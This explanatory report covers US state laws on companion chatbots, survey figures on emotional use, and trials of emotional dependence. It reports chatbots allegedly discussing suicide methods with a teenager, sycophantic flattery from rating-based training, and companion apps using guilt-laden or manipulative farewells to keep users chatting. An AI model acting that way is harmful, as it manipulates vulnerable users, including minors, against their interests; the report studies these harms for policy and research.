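# Rules for AI Companions and Chatbots Used by Minors and by People Seeking Spiritual Guidance

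## Companion chatbots, their users and the rules that apply to them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many sessions. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi offer chatbots that act as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for company or comfort, and some ask them about guilt and faith. Since 2025, a growing number of US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, most of which impose extra duties toward minors (people under 18, unless a rule sets another age). Developers, professional bodies and churches are also writing rules. There is almost no law on religious advice from chatbots.

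The main worry behind these rules is emotional dependence. Emotional reliance, which means turning to a chatbot for comfort, is not necessarily harmful. It becomes dependence when the user struggles to stop, suffers when they lose access, or lets the chatbot take the place of other people. Researchers have only begun to measure how often that happens.

### How a companion product works

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model can write in almost any voice, so the developer has to give it one. Developers usually do this with instructions that precede every conversation and are hidden from the user. These set the character's name, history, manner of speaking and limits. Developers also shape a model's tone during training, a practice that JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the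 technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes as common across the industry.

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To give a chatbot persistent memory, its operator (the company or person that makes it available to users, whether or not it built the model) stores past conversations or notes on them. When a user returns, the software adds the relevant records to the new message before the model replies. The chatbot can then ask on Tuesday about the exam a user was dreading on Monday, and over months the stored records form a detailed profile of that user.

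The app that runs the model can bring people back in the same ways as other apps, such as by sending notifications, counting daily login streaks, or giving out points and clothes for the character's avatar. The chatbot's replies can have the same effect. It may end each answer with another question, or respond to a goodbye with "I'll miss you", which JCOTS gives as an example of a design that makes leaving uncomfortable.

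Training can also contribute to this. Developers commonly adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate warmth and agreement highly. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. If a company also keeps the versions of its product that lengthen sessions or increase return visits, the product will drift toward whatever keeps people talking. Outsiders can't easily tell how far particular companies do this. JCOTS reports only "emerging evidence" that chatbot design may put engagement ahead of safety, and points out that these features can do harm without anyone intending it. The features can also help users, as when a follow-up question shows a hesitant user what else to ask.

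The main product of a dedicated companion app is a relationship with the chatbot. According to the research JCOTS reviews, such apps more often give the chatbot a face, let it claim to be sentient and allow sexualised conversation than general assistants do. People use general assistants for help with tasks, and any relationship tends to grow out of that help. In one six-month study that JCOTS describes, participants often moved from practical use to more intimate use. Both kinds of product use the same underlying technology, and their developers' aims partly overlap. Anthropic describes training its assistant Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, though it also wants them not to see more in the relationship than is there.

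JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating companion products from assistants that people use as companions. Figures it cites from the UK's AI Security Institute support this, showing that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. But the products still differ in design, and a rule aimed at sexualised personas or claims of sentience would affect the dedicated companion apps most.

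### How many people use chatbots for company or support

Published figures run from 4% to 72%. They cover different age groups, but much of the spread comes from what the researchers asked.

For adults, the best source is the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, which asked chatbot users whether they "ever use" chatbots for each of several purposes. Of all adults, 10% said yes to "for emotional support or advice" and 4% said yes to "for companionship". JCOTS attributes a combined figure of 14% to Pew, but this seems to come from adding the two shares and so probably counts some people twice, since respondents could say yes to both. Among adults under 30, the share using chatbots for emotional support or advice was twice the average (Pew Research Center, *1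 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Only 3% of adults said they used Character.AI.

Pew asked teenagers a similar question. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, along with a parent of each, in September and October 2025. Of the teenagers, 12% had "ever used" chatbots to "get emotional support or advice" and 16% for "casual conversation". Among the parents, 58% said they would not be okay with their teenager seeking emotional support this way. Some parents may also not know that their teenager uses chatbots, since 64% of the teenagers used them while 51% of parents thought their own child did.

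The 72% figure comes from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies and campaigns on children's use of media. Its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which also covered ChatGPT or Claude when used as companions. Robb later told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the true number was still large. The sample is also weaker than Pew's. About a third of it, 341 teenagers, came from a non-random panel, according to the method note in eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions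 for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

In the same survey, Robb and Mann asked how teenagers used or viewed AI companions, and 12% chose emotional or mental health support, the same share as in Pew's survey. Another 9% chose "as a friend or best friend" and 8% chose romantic or flirtatious interactions. A third of teenagers reported some social use, which also includes role-play and conversation practice. So roughly one American teenager in eight had used a chatbot for emotional support by 2025, and the 72% is better read as the share who had tried anything they would call a companion. Most users (80%) spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less.

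A more recent survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), has a higher figure but used a broader question. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems, or about a third of all the children surveyed. Because a single remark about a bad day could count, the result cannot show that emotional use tripled in half a year. One in four of the children who had talked to AI about feelings or problems said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

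These surveys reveal little about why people confide in software. In written answers published with the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), people who tell AI things they would not tell others gave some reasons. Many wrote that they did not expect to be judged, and one explained that "AI is not people so it's easier". The topics they discussed with AI included shame over past conduct, a son's death, and theology.

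### The deaths that set lawmaking in motion

Lawmakers took up the subject after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become emotionally attached to a character on Character.AI, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the product's design had made him dependent on it and contributed to his death. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta of Thornton, Colorado, began using chatbots at 13 and died within a year. Her family alleges that when she disclosed suicidal thoughts, a Character.AI chatbot continued the conversation instead of directing her to help.

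Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility.

All three teenagers had used the chatbots before they died, but it is only alleged that the chatbots caused their deaths. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the agreement ended Garcia's case before a court had decided what part the chatbot played. Wider research does not yet settle the question either. JCOTS found little evidence that design features cause harm across the population, but it recommended legislation anyway because it considered the documented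 individual cases severe enough to act on.

### Five kinds of rule

State chatbot laws generally bind the operator, meaning the organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, even if it rents the model from someone else (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). A small firm that builds its own character on OpenAI's model, for example, cannot pass the duty back to OpenAI. A teenager who gets round an age check does not break these laws, because the duties fall on operators. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved one bill. A White House order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. According to JCOTS, that exception is one reason several states concentrated on minors.

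Regulators can clarify vague statutes through rules and guidance. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under that state's law, which will bind operators if adopted. Guidance is not binding, but operators can learn from it how the enforcer interprets the law. Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and others to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots acting as companions. The companies had to answer, but the orders set no standard for their products.

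A developer's policy governs the developer's own products and, through the terms of service, binds users and any business that builds on the model. Character.AI, for instance, ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, before any statute required it to. A developer can adopt such rules quickly and apply them in every state at once, but it can also withdraw them, and outsiders have little means of checking whether they work. JCOTS lists both problems and found a lack of follow-through on earlier promises.

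The American Psychological Association has published advice on adolescents and chatbots, and the IEEE, an engineering body that sets technical standards, issued a recommended practice in 2026 on systems that imitate empathy. This professional guidance does not bind chatbot operators. Psychologists who disregard professional standards may have to answer to a licensing board, but software companies have no equivalent licence. The guidance matters to companies mainly when a legislature borrows from it or a court treats it as evidence of reasonable care.

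Religious guidance has the narrowest formal reach. A church can instruct its clergy and advise its members on whether to bring confession, prayer or grief to a chatbot, and it can set terms for any chatbot it runs. It has no authority over an outside company that offers a religious persona, meaning a chatbot character presented as a cleric, saint, prophet or deity. If a state's definition covers that product, the company owes its users the same statutory duties as any other operator. Those duties generally do not concern doctrine.

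### State laws and their dates

Counts of the state laws differ because they use different categories. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with laws specifically on companion chatbots, and treated laws on mental health chatbots separately. Most of the bill numbers below come from *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which also lists enacted chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah that fall outside the narrower count.

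Two states have since added a second law, bringing the total to fourteen laws in twelve states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's on 10 September 2026, the date shown in the table. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) covers it along with other bills. New York's followed on 28 October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) gives its bill numbers. The date for New York's first law comes from the governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reprinted as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

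| State | Law | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C (General Business Law, Article 47) | 5 November 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | 2026 (by 1 September) |
| New York | S 9051B / A 10379C | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | 2027 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 2027 |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | 2027 |
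| Oregon | SB 1546 | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | 2027 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | 2027 |
| California | SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 |

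## What emotional dependence on a chatbot is and how it has been measured

Researchers have not agreed on a test for when comfort from a chatbot becomes dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definitions so far. It does not treat emotional reliance as a problem in itself. It defines "emotional overreliance" as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that leaves the user less able to make decisions alone. It defines "relational harm" as a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, such as distress, lost self-confidence or a divorce. Overreliance is a pattern of use rather than an outcome, so it can occur without harm, and harm can occur without it.

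Overreliance overlaps heavily with emotional dependence. The main difference is that overreliance also includes deferring to the chatbot's judgment. Nguyen and colleagues would count a user as overreliant if she let the chatbot judge whether her anger at her boyfriend was justified, even if she could delete the app without missing it.

In research on decision aids, a fairly clear test of overreliance is whether a person follows the machine when it is wrong. Emotional support has no equivalent test, because nobody can say how much comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore look at how people use a chatbot and ignore the amount of use.

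Emotional dependence on a chatbot differs from heavy use, which is only an amount of time, and from loneliness, which people with busy social lives can also feel. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint MIT and OpenAI trial that measured them separately. The researchers logged minutes of use and gave participants separate questionnaires on loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socialising with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). The dependence questions covered distress at separation from the chatbot and the sense of needing it. The problematic-use questions covered compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

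### Three users

A 15-year-old girl who talks to a Character.AI character every night and also has close friends is a heavy user, but that doesn't by itself make her dependent. She would be dependent if she tried to stop and couldn't, or if she began turning down her friends to stay home with the app. Researchers couldn't tell whether she was dependent from her hours of use alone.

A widower who tells only a chatbot how he feels is relying on it exclusively, which is one of the marks of overreliance. The chatbot has displaced someone if he stopped phoning his sister after he installed the app, but not if his confidants had already died or moved away. A survey that measures his loneliness and chatbot use on a single day would record the same answers in both cases.

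The third user grieves when a company withdraws the model she talks to. This happened on a large scale when the companion app Soulmate shut down. According to earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. Distress at losing access is one sign of dependence, so most questionnaires would count her as dependent. But people also grieve for friends they never depended on. If she kept her friends, her job and her own judgment throughout, she has suffered a relational harm but showed little sign of overreliance before it. Several studies measure dependence largely by sadness at separation, which makes it hard to distinguish her case from overreliance.

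### Counting dependence in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues applied their definitions to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded histories that consisted only of role-play. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and at least one harm in 10.5% (12 histories).

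The 63.2% is not a rate of dependence, because the behaviours it counts can be mild. The most widespread, treating the AI as a genuine companion, included asking a character about its "life as a spy", and the most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. Annotators found emotional dependence in 16 histories, but the researchers' label covers any seeking of comfort or support from the AI itself, which may be no more than reliance. More extreme signs were very rare. Users indicated in five histories that they had no need to talk to others, and annotators found compulsive return to the chatbot once. The behaviours were also concentrated, with five histories containing 61% of the user messages that annotators marked. Some of the overlap that Nguyen and colleagues found between overreliance and harm comes from their own coding scheme, which lists "dependency" and "attachment" as harms.

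OpenAI, which can search far more conversations, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1,500 people in every million weekly users. The post also gives 0.15% as the share of users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

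OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect, that its estimates may change substantially, and that a search for rare cases must tolerate some false positives. The count also depends on what users type, so it would probably not include a man who cancels dinner with friends to talk to ChatGPT but never mentions doing so.

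### What the randomised trials found

Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults, whose average age was just under 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (free choice, a set personal topic and a set impersonal topic). Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week.

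The best-known result is that people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month with more emotional dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10), more problematic use (0.04), more loneliness (0.03) and less socialising (−0.05), after adjustment for their starting scores. These are only correlations, because participants decided how long to talk even though the researchers assigned the mode and topic, and a person whose week is going badly may well talk longer.

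In the paper, people who used the neutral and engaging voices scored lower on dependence than people who typed (−0.07 and −0.11) at equal daily use, but the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users. The voices also led people to talk for longer, so comparing participants at equal lengths of use undoes part of the randomisation and weakens the evidence. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* summed up this other surprise more simply, as voice making no difference.

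*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same 981 people changed their preference for talking to a human or an AI about personal issues. Participants stated their preference at the start and end of the month. Among those assigned daily personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The changes were negligible among those assigned impersonal topics. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, the difference between the groups is good evidence that talking about personal matters shifted the preference.

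This finding concerns a stated preference, though, and nobody checked whom the participants later confided in. Shi and colleagues also attribute the shift to routine conversation "with no special emotional design", but three of the nine conditions used the voice that the researchers had designed to be emotionally engaging.

A larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the warmth of the chatbot itself. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have personal experiences and acted as if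 they were invested in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish to seek AI companionship in future by almost 6. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In their sample, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. One extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when warm versions were combined with emotional topics.

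This is the best evidence that a design choice can produce something like early dependence. The effects are modest, and Kirk and colleagues note that severe dependency involves continuing despite harm, which they did not observe. Their one behavioural test also gave a less clear result than the questionnaires. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but the overall difference between the warm and cold versions was not statistically significant.

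### How dependence might develop

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) presents a series of hypotheses, for others to test, about how the design of companions could lead to harm. The trials have begun to test a few of the commonly suspected causes.

The simplest explanation for emotional dependence is that chatbots are always available. Someone who has quarrelled with her partner at midnight may find her friends asleep, but the chatbot answers at once. She feels better, so the next time she is upset she goes to it sooner. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence: each good experience makes the same choice more likely and makes people, who are sometimes busy or distracted, seem harder to turn to. The pattern can begin with a practical request, such as help with an email. The preference shift in their data fits this explanation. But neither their trial nor the one by Kirk and colleagues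 randomly assigned people to a chatbot that was harder to reach, so the trials cannot show how much constant availability matters.

Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, and found that this made no detectable difference on most measures of attachment and well-being. Participants with this model rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 in the other group, and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. Memory may make separate chats feel like a shared history, and a forgotten detail feel like a slight. Its limited effect in this study may be partly because people found warm models personalised even without memory. A month of weekday chats may also be too short for a shared history to matter much, so the result doesn't rule out an effect over years.

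Training on people's ratings rewards flattery. The ratings usually come from single conversations, which is when Kirk and colleagues found a warm model most appealing. A company that relies on these first reactions will overestimate how much users will enjoy the same manner a month later. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's May 2026 survey, more than a third of people who use AI companions said theirs agreed with them too much. Neither large trial varied flattery separately from other kinds of warmth, so it is unknown how much flattery itself contributes to dependence.

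Chatbots also mirror users' feelings. A sad message gets a gentle, sorrowful reply, which invites a more personal message. Fang and colleagues found that the text chatbot disclosed about as much about "itself" as users did about themselves, and that typed conversations were the most emotional of the three modes. They suggest that this mirroring may explain the higher dependence among people who typed. Participants who felt that the AI shared their emotions also scored slightly higher on dependence (0.04), but the direction of causation is unclear.

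In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at about half of the maximum warmth and was lower at the top of the range, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. They placed the median model released in 2025 at a little over a quarter of the maximum, and found that models had been getting warmer each year.

### Guilt and the long goodbye

Users of companions report guilt about leaving them. One woman in the histories that Nguyen and colleagues studied told her companion that she felt guilty for not making enough time for it. Some apps seem to play on this guilt. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app.

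Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' criteria. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer, and others tempted the user with a secret or a photo. A few described the character grabbing the user by the arm. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none. A companion app can evidently work without such replies, although the audit can't establish whether the companies behind the other five designed them or the models learned them in training.

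De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 US adults talk with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people who got a neutral goodbye in return stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. Every other manipulative reply also kept people longer than the neutral one.

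Replies that hinted at a secret kept people in the conversation by making them curious. Pushier replies made people angry, and they stayed just long enough to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Many people replied out of politeness, and about three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

The experiment does not rule out a role for guilt in dependence, because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes and guilt normally needs a relationship. But it measured the extra minutes people stayed after a single goodbye, which is far from showing that they were unable to stop. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to give up the app, and the needy and coercive ones were among the worst. An app that uses these farewells could therefore lengthen a session but lose the user later.

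### Relief from loneliness

There is reasonably good evidence that companions make people feel better over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a study from another team that included De Freitas, people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.64 before a session and was about 7.6 points lower afterwards. They had underestimated how much it would help. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers felt like attention, so the drop within each session is more informative than the weekly trend.

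A trial at the University of British Columbia followed people for twice as long and compared a chatbot with human company. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. But only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

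Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the chance to give support may be what conversations with Sam lacked. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, cautioned that students meet new people all the time and that companions might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults. The result may therefore not hold for someone like the widower.

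Kirk and colleagues also found that warm chatbots improved mood right after a conversation, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but that this effect shrank over the following weeks. After four weeks, they found no effect of warmth on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggested that discussing politics had helped slightly and discussing emotional topics had had no effect, but participants were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation or four-week study.

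Companions may not be especially habit-forming, at least for people who did not seek them out. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people chat with a companion or play word games for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small group who formed a strong habit.

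### What happens over a year

Longer studies are less encouraging, but their participants chose how much to use a chatbot. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, UK, Canada and Australia four times in 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Results on this second measure, the more reliable of the two, favour the view that loneliness drives use. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

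Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more by the end. People who were more engaged with it at follow-up spent somewhat less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.14 to −0.17, depending on the type of engagement), and people with less in-person contact reported lower well-being.

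This is consistent with the chatbot displacing friends, but the link between chatbot engagement and well-being through in-person contact was tiny, at −0.02. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot engagement and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or the friends had already drifted away. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take that survey, and they may have been the happiest or the unhappiest.

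An earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory found a similar pattern among users with few social ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that those who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This finding is equally consistent with companions harming users and with unhappy people turning to companions for help.

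### What is still unproved, especially about minors

The trials can identify causes because they assign participants at random, but those participants are ordinary adults paid to chat for a few minutes a day. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. The people legislators worry about may talk for hours, over years, with a character they chose. The long surveys and donated conversations include such people, but they can't show what those people would have been like without the app.

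Most of the measures also rely on self-reports. Someone who has just spent a month with a friendly chatbot may report sadness at parting because it seems polite, and a dependent user may deny having a problem. Counts of behaviour, such as failed attempts to quit or evenings spent with friends before and after chatbot use, would be more convincing but are rare in this research.

The evidence on minors is even more limited. The large trials recruited adults, as did Folk and Dunn. The main recent study of teenagers, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), analysed 3,930 posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers did not know the writers' ages, so they used a language model to judge whether each writer was likely to be between 13 and 17, based on clues such as references to parents and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was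 right about 91% of the time.

In these posts, young people said companions comforted them, let them explore who they were and helped them rehearse difficult conversations. They also described becoming emotionally dependent, neglecting schoolwork and replacing friends with companions. Many felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial, which suggests that telling users "this is an AI" may do little to prevent attachment.

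The study reports no effect sizes and cannot be used to estimate how common dependence is. Namvarpour and colleagues selected posts with search terms for attachment, distress and attempts to quit, then extracted passages about dependence. A contented teenager who uses a chatbot every night and still sees her friends has little reason to write such a post. The posts are good evidence that some young people become dependent and of how it feels to them.

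Adolescents are plausibly at greater risk because they are still learning to argue, make up and cope with frustration, but no trial has tested this. The adult data don't show a simple trend towards more dependence at younger ages either. Among Fang and colleagues' participants, the older ones ended slightly more dependent. Researchers know even less about remedies. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most of the proposed safeguards had never been built. Where researchers had evaluated one, they often measured whether it worked technically but not whether it protected anyone.

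### Where researchers agree

In November 2025, a workshop at Stanford brought together academics, campaigners and staff of companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. Its organisers, Linthicum, Hancock and colleagues, published the results in *AI Companions* in September 2026. Anthropic co-organised the workshop and employed two of the paper's seven authors, and the other five also co-wrote the year-long Character.AI study. The results are therefore a consensus among people with a stake in the subject.

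They treat companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so dependence can develop on ChatGPT as well as on Replika. They accept that companions can relieve loneliness and help people practise social skills, but that the same features can isolate or manipulate them. They consider it an open empirical question whether the good outweighs the bad overall. They are more definite that a companion should be designed to help people towards human relationships, not replace them. They also want companies to share data with independent researchers, who lack the companies' records of real use.

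Participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster with adult users, how far companies should restrict erotic role-play between them, and when protecting these users becomes paternalism. Better data would help with the first dispute more than with the last, which is about how free adults should be to choose a relationship that others think is bad for them.

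## Which chatbots and which users the rules cover

People can become dependent on a general assistant as well as on a dedicated companion app, so legislators have to decide which other chatbots their rules should cover besides companion apps. State laws draw this line in three main ways. Most of the stricter duties protect only minors, so operators also have to know or guess their users' ages.

### Three definitions of the product

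California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion Chatbots*) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of what its developer intended. The definition covers an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", a capability that includes having human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that a product is covered if it can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts it to, which probably includes some general assistants. SB 1119, the second California law and the one the paper's title refers to, keeps the same definition. Most other states also look for human-like features and a lasting relationship.

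Colorado's test is broader. It covers any AI system open to the general public that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound, according to the legislature's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). A chatbot that retains no memory of its users between sessions can meet this test. The word "adaptive", which probably excludes chatbots that follow fixed scripts, was not in the summary of the bill as introduced, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Tobey and colleagues found similarly broad language in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska.

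New York's 2026 law covers even more. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Despite the name, the product need not offer companionship or simulate a person. The law prohibits certain "unsafe" features for minors. An operator could avoid checking ages by removing all of these features for everyone, but that would be hard because they include flattery and any use of personal matters the user mentioned in an earlier session.

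The bill text gives the law's January start date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave 1 June 2027 instead, and that a memo the governor issued when signing the bill might change the date.

### What the laws exempt

Every state with a companion chatbot law except Hawaii exempts chatbots for business use or other narrow functions. California exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. SB 1119 adds exemptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and for employers that provide one to their staff.

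Colorado has a longer list of exemptions. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, it includes developer and research tools, help with transactions, internal business systems, characters at entertainment venues, and some health-care and school tools. In July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked the state to clarify a vague exemption for chatbots limited to a "narrow and discrete topic".

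Under the state's draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the department would look for a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. Chatbots that work through menus or fixed rules would qualify only if they could not produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. These are the proposed rules as published in August. The Colorado Attorney General has set a hearing for 26 October 2026 and promised a revised draft before it, according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

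New York has only three exemptions: customer service, "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and internal business use. A chatbot qualifies for either of the first two only if it cannot discuss anything else. A shop could lose the exemption if its returns assistant also consoled a customer about a break-up. An assistant built on a general language model may well do this unless the shop has blocked it.

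### Five products under three laws

Courts have had little opportunity to apply these definitions, so the table below gives likely results based on the wording.

| Product | California | Colorado | New York, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant | Probably covered | Probably covered if it is a separate product | Probably covered |
| Homework tutor | Depends on whether it can sustain a relationship | Exempt if it is a qualifying school tool | Covered unless it counts as research help and can discuss nothing else |
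| AI game character | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Covered |
| Scripture chatbot | Depends on whether it can sustain a relationship | Probably covered | Probably covered |

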